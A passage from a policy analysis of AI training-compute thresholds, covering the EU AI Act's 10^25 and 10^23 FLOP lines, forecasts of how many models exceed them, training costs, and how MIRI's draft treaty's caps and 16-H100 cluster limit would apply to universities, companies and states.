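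Developers without enough hardware can rent it. An efficient run takes about 2.8 million H100-hours, over which the chips depreciate by about $4 million. The rent would have to cover this depreciation, electricity and the cloud company's margin. A start-up could afford that with one good funding round.

At a threshold of 130,000 H100e, inspectors would have to visit known sites in two countries. At 1,300 H100e, at least nine countries have documented machines that are large enough: the United States, China, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

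### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Both are 90% ranges.

The forecast is based on Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which has compute estimates for more than 450 entries. It was fitted to the 296 models released from 2017 to 2023. It excludes 2024 because Epoch AI adds models some months after release, and the data for that year still looked incomplete.

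Epoch AI's own forecast for 10^26 FLOP, from the following month, started with the cost of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning instead estimated the total computing power the world would use for AI and divided it among models.

Kumar and Manning assumed that this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute in Epoch AI's data and the 3.4-fold annual growth in computing power for AI that Romeo Dean forecast for the *AI 2027* scenario. They gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they admit was subjective. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that, with the rest going to serving users and running experiments.

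Kumar and Manning then divided the year's training compute among runs of different sizes. In past data, each tenfold size band had received roughly ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. They therefore gave about 90% of the compute to runs within a factor of ten of the year's largest, 9% to runs between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest, and so on. They gave the largest run between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. Within each band, they drew models at random until the band's compute was used up, then counted how many were above each line. They repeated this 1,000 times to get their ranges.

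**Kumar and Manning's forecast: median and 90% range**

| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | Models released that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

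Kumar and Manning tested the method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and all the true figures fell within their predicted ranges, but they had also fitted the method to data from those years, which weakens the test. Epoch AI's mid-2025 count of 33 is better evidence. It is almost halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

The figures for 2028 are much less certain. In the median forecast, three models have passed 10^28 FLOP by then, so a model just above the Act's line would have used about a thousandth of their training compute. Few models that far behind the frontier count as notable, so Kumar and Manning regard their medians as underestimates. When they allowed for the missing models by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute, the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to as many as 359.

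The forecast number of models also differs from the number the AI Office will supervise. Some models will never be on sale in Europe, and some developers may keep a model out of the EU to avoid the rules. But the forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, which may have duties of their own.

### Why a fixed line gathers models

The last column of the forecast uses a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. A regulator could identify the model trained with the most compute at the start of each quarter and, for the next three months, apply its rules to any model trained with more than a tenth of that amount. The number of models covered would stay at about 15 a year, while the number released each year above 10^25 FLOP would more than double.

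A little algebra shows why. Call the year's total training compute T and the largest run's share of it s, so that the largest run uses sT. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 0.9T between them, and their typical size is about 0.32sT. The number of such models is therefore

0.9T / 0.32sT ≈ 2.8 / s

However fast the industry grows, the number of models near the top depends only on the largest run's share of total compute. If that run takes 5%, there is room for 56 such models, and if it takes half, there is room for five or six.

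This cancellation does not occur with a fixed line, because the largest run keeps moving further above it. Each extra order of magnitude between the two adds about 15 new models a year, since a tenth of the compute goes to models a tenth of the size. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the gap widens by 0.6 orders of magnitude, which raises the number of new models each year by about nine. The medians follow this pattern closely: 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

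For 2028, the fair comparison is between 48 new models above the fixed line and 15 above the moving one, a threefold difference. Comparing 165 with 15 would be misleading, because the 165 includes every model ever released above 10^25 FLOP, while the 15 covers only one year.

A regulator could also set the threshold by rank. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest at its release, a standard that rises as models grow. Either kind of moving threshold would suit an office with enough staff to evaluate about a dozen models a year. The Commission has the power to change the Act's threshold, and could approximate a moving one by raising it every year or two.

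Whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold should rise as developers train larger models depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being more capable than anything society has prepared for, last year's largest models matter less once larger ones exist. But if a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after a rival has trained one with a hundred times as much compute.

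### Why a moving line cannot serve as a cap

Suppose the largest run to date is 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a treaty bans any run above a tenth of the record. The limit is then 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If everyone obeys, nobody sets a new record, so the limit stays fixed at a tenth of whatever the record was when the treaty took effect.

If someone breaks the treaty with a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the limit rises to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and everyone else may legally train models with ten times as much compute as before. A country that wanted a looser cap could therefore get one by cheating and then admitting it.

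A developer would also find it harder to check its compute against a moving limit than a fixed one, because it would need to know the size of its rivals' largest training runs, which they rarely publish.

A treaty could let its members revise a fixed cap. The moving thresholds that Kumar and Manning describe only go up, but treaty members might well need to lower their cap, because better training methods make a model of any given size more capable each year.

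If everyone obeyed a fixed cap, the number of models above the line would stop growing, but the number of owners able to break it would continue to grow. If the world's stock of AI chips has grown 2.6-fold since December 2025, it could now form up to about 40,000 clusters of 1,300 H100e, compared with 15,000 a year ago.

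## The 10^23 FLOP line for general-purpose models

The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the AI Act's systemic-risk line, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. An efficient developer can reach it in 90 days with about 13 H100s, which fit into two ordinary servers. Hundreds of known models exceed it, including one from a university research group in Rome.

### A test for what counts as general-purpose

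The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and performs a wide range of tasks competently. A small company cannot easily tell from this definition whether its model qualifies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore contain a simpler test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written description into images or video.

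The figure is based on the Act's preamble, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. The Commission looked at eight widely used models of roughly that size. Seven had taken between 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The eighth, with 3.8 billion parameters, had taken 7.5 × 10^22, while a model with 600 million parameters was above the line because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute.

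The AI Office first proposed a line at 10^22 FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it to 10^23 because academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of its original example models purely for research. The change probably excluded well over a hundred models, since hundreds were already above 10^22 FLOP in early 2024 and only about 80 were known to be above 10^23.

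The test can wrongly include or exclude models, and the Commission allows for exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech or read text aloud passes the test but is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model that forecasts the weather or plays chess fails the test regardless of compute, since it generates neither language nor pictures. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even below 10^23 FLOP. A cap based on compute alone would not make these distinctions, so at 10^23 FLOP it would ban the larger weather and transcription models along with the chatbots.

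The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it can revise the line without new legislation.

### What a provider has to do

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers that release a model free of charge under a genuinely open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and need no representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

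These duties apply once the provider supplies the model in the EU. Uploading it to a public repository counts as supply, and internal use can too. A bank that trained a general-purpose model and used it only to assess its customers' loan applications would probably be a provider, because that use affects people's rights. The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so it is less clear whether the duties apply to a university that gives a model away for research.

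Most companies adapt someone else's model instead of training their own. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that such companies should not carry the full burden of the Act for small modifications. They become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and then they need to document only their own changes. If they cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the model is not in the systemic-risk category, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP. Four or five H100s could perform that much computation in 90 days. For a model trained with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the limit would be six times as high, so companies adapting a model may avoid some documentation if its developer publishes the training compute.

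The Commission does not appear to have published an estimate of how many providers the 10^23 FLOP line covers. The AI Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies in August 2026, which gives a minimum. The total is probably several times higher, judging by the models that outsiders have found.

### Models known to be above the line

Epoch AI keeps a dataset of "large-scale" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. In May 2025 it knew of at least 324 models that were likely above that line. Two months later The Stack reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above the line and another 126 that might be. The two counts add up to 327, so the 324 probably include more than a hundred models whose developers had disclosed too little for a firm estimate.

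*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) presented the first version of the dataset in April 2024, with 81 confirmed models and 86 possible ones. The combined total nearly doubled in the next 14 months. In December 2026 it would be about 530 if it has since grown by the same number of models each month, or nearer 780 if it has grown at the same percentage rate. Some of the past growth may reflect better searching, which would make the higher figure less likely.

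Nobody appears to have counted the developers. If they averaged 2.75 models each, as developers of models above 10^25 FLOP did in mid-2025, 324 models would come from about 120 developers. The average could easily differ at this level, because some companies release a family of models in different sizes, while a university group may train only one. There would be about 160 developers at an average of two models each, and about 65 at an average of five.

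American organisations developed 43 of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed, Chinese organisations 19, and DeepMind, then a separate British laboratory within Google, six. Another ten each came from a single other country, and three came from international collaborations. Rahman and colleagues count 18 countries in total. The United States, China, Britain and the countries behind those ten models make up at most 13, so at least five countries took part only as partners in a collaboration.

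Counts by country depend heavily on how analysts treat such partnerships. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's data, updated to May 2026. It counts a model once for each country where an author's institution is based, so its national totals can add up to more than the number of models.

Companies developed 71 of the 81 models by themselves. Universities developed two by themselves and six with companies, and government institutions developed the other two. The known developers of models above 10^23 FLOP were still mostly businesses in 2024, and Google, Meta and OpenAI were among those with the most models.

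### Why public lists miss so many

Only 156 of the 324 models Epoch AI found were notable. A model can qualify by setting a record, attracting more than 1,000 citations, reaching a million monthly users or costing over a million dollars to develop, among other criteria. A competent but unremarkable model trained with 10^23 FLOP meets none of these. Epoch AI thinks notable models could be only a quarter of the total this far below the frontier. If so, there were about 624 models, nearly twice as many as it found.

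Many developers also publish too little for anyone to estimate their compute. Of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for 44. It expects its most confident estimates to be within a factor of three of the true value and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Even a model with a confident estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore be below the line.

The original search was most likely to miss small models and models reported only in languages it didn't cover. Rahman and colleagues examined leaderboards, searched Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads, and read the first 100 results of news searches in 15 languages. The billion-parameter filter would have excluded the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's examples. The languages included Chinese, Arabic and Korean but not Italian, Polish, Vietnamese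 or Indonesian. Epoch AI has since automated its search and runs it weekly, but it still can't find models that leave no public trace.

Public lists probably undercount companies' models more than universities', because some companies publish almost nothing about their models, while university researchers usually want people to read about their work. Cybersecurity companies such as Darktrace and McAfee, for example, sell products that may depend on large models of their own, but they do not publish the technical details. Customers often cannot tell whether the chatbot on a company's website runs on a model that the company trained or on one that it rents from OpenAI.

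Secrecy about a model near the frontier attracts attention because rivals and journalists want to know how it was made, but hardly anyone asks about a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. A government that wanted a full list at 10^23 FLOP would have to require registration, and it would have little independent evidence of who had failed to register.

### What a run costs

Thirteen H100s running for 90 days provide about 28,000 chip-hours. Cloud companies mostly advertised H100s at $2 to $4 an hour in 2025. The table shows what an efficient run and two less efficient ones would cost at each of those two prices.

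**Cost of renting H100s for a run of 10^23 FLOP**

| Settings | Chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% utilisation | 28,000 | $56,000 | $112,000 |
| 16-bit, 50% utilisation | 56,000 | $112,000 | $224,000 |
| 16-bit, 20% utilisation | 140,000 | $280,000 | $560,000 |

Rental prices vary with demand, but on Epoch AI's figures the chips would lose about $40,000 in value during the efficient run, which is a rough minimum for the cost of renting them.

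Published estimates are usually higher. Rahman and colleagues put the cost at "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more", based on cloud prices in December 2023 and utilisation of 30% to 50%. Many developers then still used the older A100. At the speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for the A100, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 185,000 chip-hours, more than six times as many as the efficient H100 run. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost about $370,000.

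Other estimates include much more than the training run itself. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the investment needed for a model at 10^24 FLOP at about €61 million, including €19 million for chips and other hardware, less than €0.1 million for electricity, and €41 million for a year's staff pay. The staff figure was half of what OpenAI spent on its employees in 2022. The Future Society assumed that hardware and energy costs would vary in proportion to compute but staff costs would stay the same. On that basis, a model at 10^23 FLOP would cost €43 million, more than 95% of it for staff, which is clearly too high for a small team.

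The Future Society counted the cost of buying chips because, in 2023, cloud companies often lacked clusters large enough for a leading developer's run. A developer that needs only two servers can rent them, but it still needs people who know how to collect data and train a model, and it will probably carry out several trial runs first. A realistic budget for a first model might therefore be a few times the rental cost in the table, plus salaries, which an ordinary research grant could cover.

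### Who trains models of this size

The table gives one example each of several kinds of developer. The compute figures are calculated from parameter and token counts using the usual rule.

**Selected models above 10^23 FLOP from developers outside the largest AI companies**

| Developer | Kind of organisation | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
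| Sapienza University of Rome | University | Minerva-7B | 7.4 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Bloomberg | Financial information company | BloombergGPT | 50 billion | 0.57 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Baichuan | Chinese start-up | Baichuan 2 13B | 13 billion | 2.6 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| BigScience | International research collaboration | BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
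| Barcelona Supercomputing Center | National computing centre | Salamandra-7B | 7.8 billion | 12.9 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 |
| Arc Institute | Biology laboratory | Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

Several of these developers did not own a large cluster. Sapienza used Leonardo, an Italian public supercomputer, BigScience used Jean Zay, a French one, and Bloomberg rented chips from Amazon. A rule for chip owners would therefore have bound the supercomputing centres and Amazon, while a rule for developers would have bound a university department and a financial company.

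Developers trained these models mainly to serve particular languages or industries, rather than to compete at the frontier. Minerva's developers wanted a model trained on Italian text from the start, and Salamandra serves a similar purpose for Spanish, Catalan and other European languages. Bloomberg wanted a model that worked well with financial documents. Each developer could have adapted an American or Chinese model instead, probably at lower cost, but then someone else would have chosen most of the training data.

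Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, took more than 20 times 10^23 FLOP to train, but it fails the Commission's test because it generates DNA rather than language. President Biden's revoked order, by contrast, applied its 10^23 line only to biological models, which might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The same amount of compute may therefore matter much more in one field than in another.

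Hospitals are closer to the 10^23 FLOP line. The University of Florida and its hospital system worked with NVIDIA to train GatorTronGPT, a 20-billion-parameter model, on 277 billion words of clinical and general text. If each word counts as one token, a single pass through that text takes about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and just over three passes would cross the line. Most hospitals have far less text and would be more likely to adapt an existing model, which usually takes far too little compute to make them providers.

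### What changes between 10^25 and 10^23

**The two European lines compared**

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s for an efficient 90-day run | 1,300 | 13 |
| Rental cost of that run | $5.6–11 million | $56,000–112,000 |
| Known models, mid-2025 | 33 | At least 324, some unconfirmed |
| Developers | 12 | Perhaps 65–160 |
| Developers' countries | 4 (mid-2025) | 18 (April 2024) |

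Lowering the line from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP increases the number of known models about tenfold. The number of organisations able to cross it grows by much more, though nobody has a good estimate. Rahman and colleagues thought it would be useful to identify the organisations capable of training secret models above 10^23 FLOP, but left the task to others. A list of likely developers at 10^25 FLOP could start with the owners of large clusters and a few well-funded start-ups, but at 10^23 it would have to include any organisation with about $100,000 and a few skilled engineers.

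The chips are also far harder to find, because a cluster of 13 H100e can fit in an ordinary server room and draw only 10 to 20 kilowatts. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could have formed at most 1.5 million such clusters, though the real number is much lower. The University of Cape Town could reach 10^23 FLOP in under two months if it spent a tenth of its $4.2 million grant on Blackwell chips at Indosat's price. Even MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

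At least 13 states have documented machines large enough to reach 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. These are the states already known to have larger AI clusters, plus Italy and Spain, which have large enough supercomputers. The true number is probably several times higher, because a pair of eight-chip servers is a normal purchase for a university or a medium-sized company, and buyers have no reason to publish it. Treaty negotiators would therefore have to persuade states with no frontier AI industry to accept inspections of laboratories and company server rooms.

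About 90% of the known models above 10^23 FLOP in mid-2025 were below 10^25. Some were small models from Google, Meta and other large developers, so counting them would not add any new developers. The rest include much of the world's work on national languages, specialised models for business, and biology. Training a model with 10^23 FLOP takes about a five-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. A ban at that level would stop a great deal of research to prevent training runs of a size that leading developers passed years ago.

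However, a small training run can produce a capable model. GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, was the leading language model of 2020, and better methods now achieve more with the same compute. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model towards the smaller one's total. A start-up that distilled a leading model could therefore stay below 10^23 FLOP by the Commission's count while benefiting from a run thousands of times that size.

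## A proposed treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors from 10^22

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states to stop work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet, but their figures for training runs, chips and deadlines make it possible to work out whom the draft would bind.

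*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, only four of which specify thresholds. Two would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and one would ban those above 10^25. MIRI's proposal has the lowest threshold, at 10^24, and is the only one of the eight with a fixed ban on post-training.

### The limits and what they require

**Limits in the draft treaty**

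| Limit | Level | Rule above it | H100s for a 90-day run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 1.3 | $5,600–11,000 to rent |
| Post-training threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 13 | $56,000–112,000 to rent |
| Strict threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 130 | $560,000–1.1 million to rent |
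| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100e | Declaration and monitoring | – | $500,000 to buy (2025) |

The rental costs assume an efficient run at $2 to $4 per chip-hour.

The developer's government would first have to report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. The report would include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only methods on an approved list, and the inspectorate could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

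For runs just above 10^22 FLOP, the inspection would probably cost more than the computation. A Brazilian university that wanted to spend $6,000 on such a run would need an American and a Chinese official on site before it could start.

The inspectorate could exempt work it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. The number of developers the ban stops would therefore depend partly on which exemptions officials grant after the treaty takes effect.

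### An earlier treaty with the same ban

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), two years before MIRI did. Their treaty would also regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP, and its members would review the thresholds at least once a year. It asks states to report large concentrations of advanced hardware but doesn't specify a number of chips. One H100 can reach 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days, so the lower threshold is of little use for deciding which hardware owners should report.

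A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), argued that governments could monitor a cap because only a few major data centres were powerful enough for advanced AI development. That was a reasonable description of the frontier in 2023, but a ban at 10^24 FLOP now reaches far below the frontier. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts the median training compute of notable models at 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023, 3 × 10^24 in 2024 and 4 × 10^24 in 2025. The samples are small, at 37 to 65 models a year, and leave out models with no compute estimate. Still, the ban would have allowed most notable models from 2023 and stopped at least half of those from each of the next two years.

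### Who has trained above the ban

Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. The true number was probably near the top of that range or above it. Epoch AI knew of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP at the time and at least 324 that were likely above 10^23. If the count rises by the same factor with each tenfold drop in the threshold, about 100 models were above 10^24. The yearly medians alone imply that at least 43 notable models from 2024 and 2025 were above 10^24, and many models of this size are not notable.

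Nobody seems to have counted the developers of models above 10^24 FLOP. If they average 2.75 models each, as developers of models above 10^25 FLOP do, 50 to 100 models would come from 18 to 36 developers. Both the model and developer counts must be higher now. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has probably grown by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 since mid-2025, and the same growth would put 75 to 240 models above 10^24 FLOP.

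The treaty would let people keep using existing models of any size, but it would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how the treaty's rules would apply to some known models if their developers wanted to train them from scratch after it took effect.

**How the draft would treat new models of a known size**

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
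| GatorTronGPT | University of Florida and NVIDIA | 3.3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Minerva-7B | Sapienza University of Rome | 1.1 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| Salamandra-7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 6.0 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom and partners | 2 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Evo 2 | Arc Institute | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned unless exempt |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned |
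| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Banned |

The treaty would considerably restrict governments that want their own language models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), which examines Brazil and Mexico, takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP as the minimum for a model that could support a country's institutions. That is about what DeepSeek-V3 used and three times what the treaty would allow. Countries can train smaller models, such as Minerva and Salamandra, but they would need permission from Washington and Beijing. Many governments fund these projects to depend less on both.

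### The limit on heavy modification

The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which it defines to include any further training of a model that predates the treaty. It includes this limit because developers have already released many large models for anyone to download. Inspectors cannot recall those copies, but a treaty can forbid large changes to them. Under the 10^24 FLOP ban alone, a developer could download Llama 3.1 405B and legally add 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The result might well be more capable than any model a rival could legally train from scratch.

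Ordinary adaptation would stay far below the limit of 10^23 FLOP. A company would have to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 240 billion tokens to reach it, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of company documents takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP and needs no permission. A hospital group with a very large archive could exceed the limit, though. Training the same model once on the 277 billion words behind GatorTronGPT would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would need a medical exemption from the inspectorate.

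Reasoning models are a clearer case. Post-training made up about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's total training compute, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times the post-training limit. A developer that repeated this work on an existing copy of DeepSeek-V3 would break the treaty without training a base model.

*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models for national use, describes another likely breach. Its larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and its smaller one 1.6 × 10^23. The larger needed about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, which 41 chips could provide in 90 days. The developers had also adjusted the values of earlier models in the same project, using 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP for one and 1.2 × 10^20 for another, and those changes would need no approval under the draft. The post-training limit therefore restrains attempts to make an old model much more capable, but it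 would do little to stop someone from removing a model's safety training with little compute.

The EU's rule for modified models instead compares the compute used for the new training with that used for the original. A company that modifies Llama 3.1 405B becomes a provider under the AI Act only if the modification uses more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is over a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, so the treaty could prohibit a modification too small to make the company a provider under the AI Act.

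The draft also leaves open whether successive rounds of post-training are counted together. A developer could try to split a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP into ten runs of 9 × 10^22 on the same model. Each would need approval, so inspectors could spot the pattern if the developer declared the runs.

### Why the cluster limit follows from the cap

At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, 73 days to reach 10^23 and 731 days to reach 10^24. Rule-makers can also choose a cap and how long an unmonitored owner should need to break it, then calculate the number of chips. If they choose two years, the largest unmonitored cluster would be 16 H100s for a cap at 10^24 FLOP, 160 for 10^25 and 16,000 for 10^27.

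The two-year figure assumes that the violator trains efficiently. The run would take four years at 16-bit precision, and ten if utilisation were also 20%. Few people would start an illegal project that would take that long.

The margin is much smaller for the draft's other limits. The owner of 16 H100s could exceed the post-training limit in under 11 weeks on chips that nobody has to declare. For runs of that size or smaller, the requirement to seek approval depends largely on developers' honesty.

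Other proposals leave a wider margin relative to their caps. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the cluster speeds above which two of these proposals would require licensing or monitoring. The H100 figures below assume 8-bit precision, and the times assume 50% utilisation.

**How long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to break each ban**

| Proposal | Ban (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster | Time to reach the ban |
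|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | About 500 H100s | 63 years |
| A separate proposal by Miotti | 10^27 | About 50 H100s | 630 years |

MIRI's ban threshold is a thousand times lower than the other two, but its cluster limit is only about three times lower than Miotti's and 30 times lower than Aguirre's. The proposals therefore differ much more in which training runs they forbid than in which chip owners they cover.

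MIRI could hardly have used the same safety margins as rival proposals. To ensure that a cheat would need 63 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to monitor anyone with at least half an H100's computing power. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an H100 as three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so half of one equals roughly two to five home computers.

### Which chip owners the draft covers

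A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit, so they are not covered. Adding a third server in the same building would bring all three under the definition. Read literally, this would apply even if the servers belonged to three different tenants of a shared data centre, because the definition does not mention who owns the chips.

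The current text also covers sets of chips with more memory than 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread an illegal run across many small sites.

With newer hardware, a single server can be enough. The draft measures chips by 16-bit speed, and a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, so one eight-chip B200 server counts as about 18 H100s. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell chips, the server would cost about $345,000, roughly two-thirds of what 16 H100s cost in 2025.

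MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the draft would cover many universities, along with hospitals, start-ups and companies that have bought a server or two to run models privately. It might also cover some owners of gaming hardware, since its definition of AI chips can include repurposed processors. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s are equivalent to 48 to 160 consumer PCs. An animation studio could have that many graphics cards in one room, but the draft would almost never cover a household.

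The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could have formed at most 1.25 million clusters of 16. At recent growth rates, that maximum would now be about 3 million. The true number is far lower because most chips are in much larger clusters, but no public source lists the small ones.

At least 13 states have documented machines above the cluster limit, and South Africa will probably join them when the University of Cape Town spends its grant. In practice the treaty would bind every state that wants AI hardware, because only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that withdrew would have to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable.

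The owner of a covered cluster would have to let its government register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. The government would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners of small clusters might also have to move their chips to a shared site. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

The treaty's rule on chip transfers applies to smaller quantities than its cluster limit. States must give the inspectorate 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the inspectorate must approve it. The text sets no minimum quantity, so a strict reading could cover the sale of one second-hand chip. That probably isn't the intention, since the commentary asks only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales above 1 H100e.

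### The registration timetable

An appendix to the draft proposes that authorities register the largest clusters first. The table lists the registration deadline for each group of clusters and the time those clusters would need to reach 10^24 FLOP.

**Registration deadlines and the time needed to break the ban**

| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | Up to 1.2 days |
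| 1,000–10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2–12 days |
| 100–1,000 | Day 100 | 12–117 days |
| 16–100 | Year 2 | 117–731 days |

The detection deadlines are slightly shorter than the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100e takes nearly 12 days, and authorities should find it by day 10. A cluster of 100 takes 117 days, and they should find it by day 100.

The larger clusters in a group could finish a forbidden run well before the deadline. An owner with 900 H100e would need 13 days per run and could complete seven by day 100. An owner with 90 H100e would need 130 days per run and could complete five within two years. The draft partly addresses this for clusters above 1,000 H100e, which governments are expected to have started tracking before the treaty takes effect. It sets no such expectation for smaller clusters.

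The appendix's timetable also conflicts with Article V, which gives each state 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate all its covered clusters and submit a register of them. The appendix allows until year 2 for clusters between 16 and 100 H100e, about 20 months longer, so a state that followed it exactly would breach Article V from day 121.

The two can be partly reconciled. Under the appendix's schedule, owners should have reported all covered clusters to their governments by day 100, so the remaining months would be for finding owners who had not reported. On that reading, states could submit a register on time. But Article V requires them to locate every cluster, including hidden ones, which would take much longer on the appendix's assumptions.

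The conflict could have serious consequences in a treaty between rivals, because a state accused of a violation has five days to respond and a confirmed violation can lead to sanctions. If every member missed the deadline for small clusters, each would have a valid complaint against all the others. The commentary on Article V adds to the confusion by suggesting a different schedule, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 H100e and another 30 for those above 10,000. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that need more study, and negotiators would have to settle on one set of dates.

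### The dispute over 16 chips

One reader objected online that the cluster limit was too low. They calculated that 16 H100s would take about 1,980 years to match the largest known training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader thought a safe limit could be higher. They proposed keeping frontier models about 50 years out of reach of any unmonitored cluster and, after allowing for a tenfold improvement in training methods, arrived at a limit of 64 H100s.

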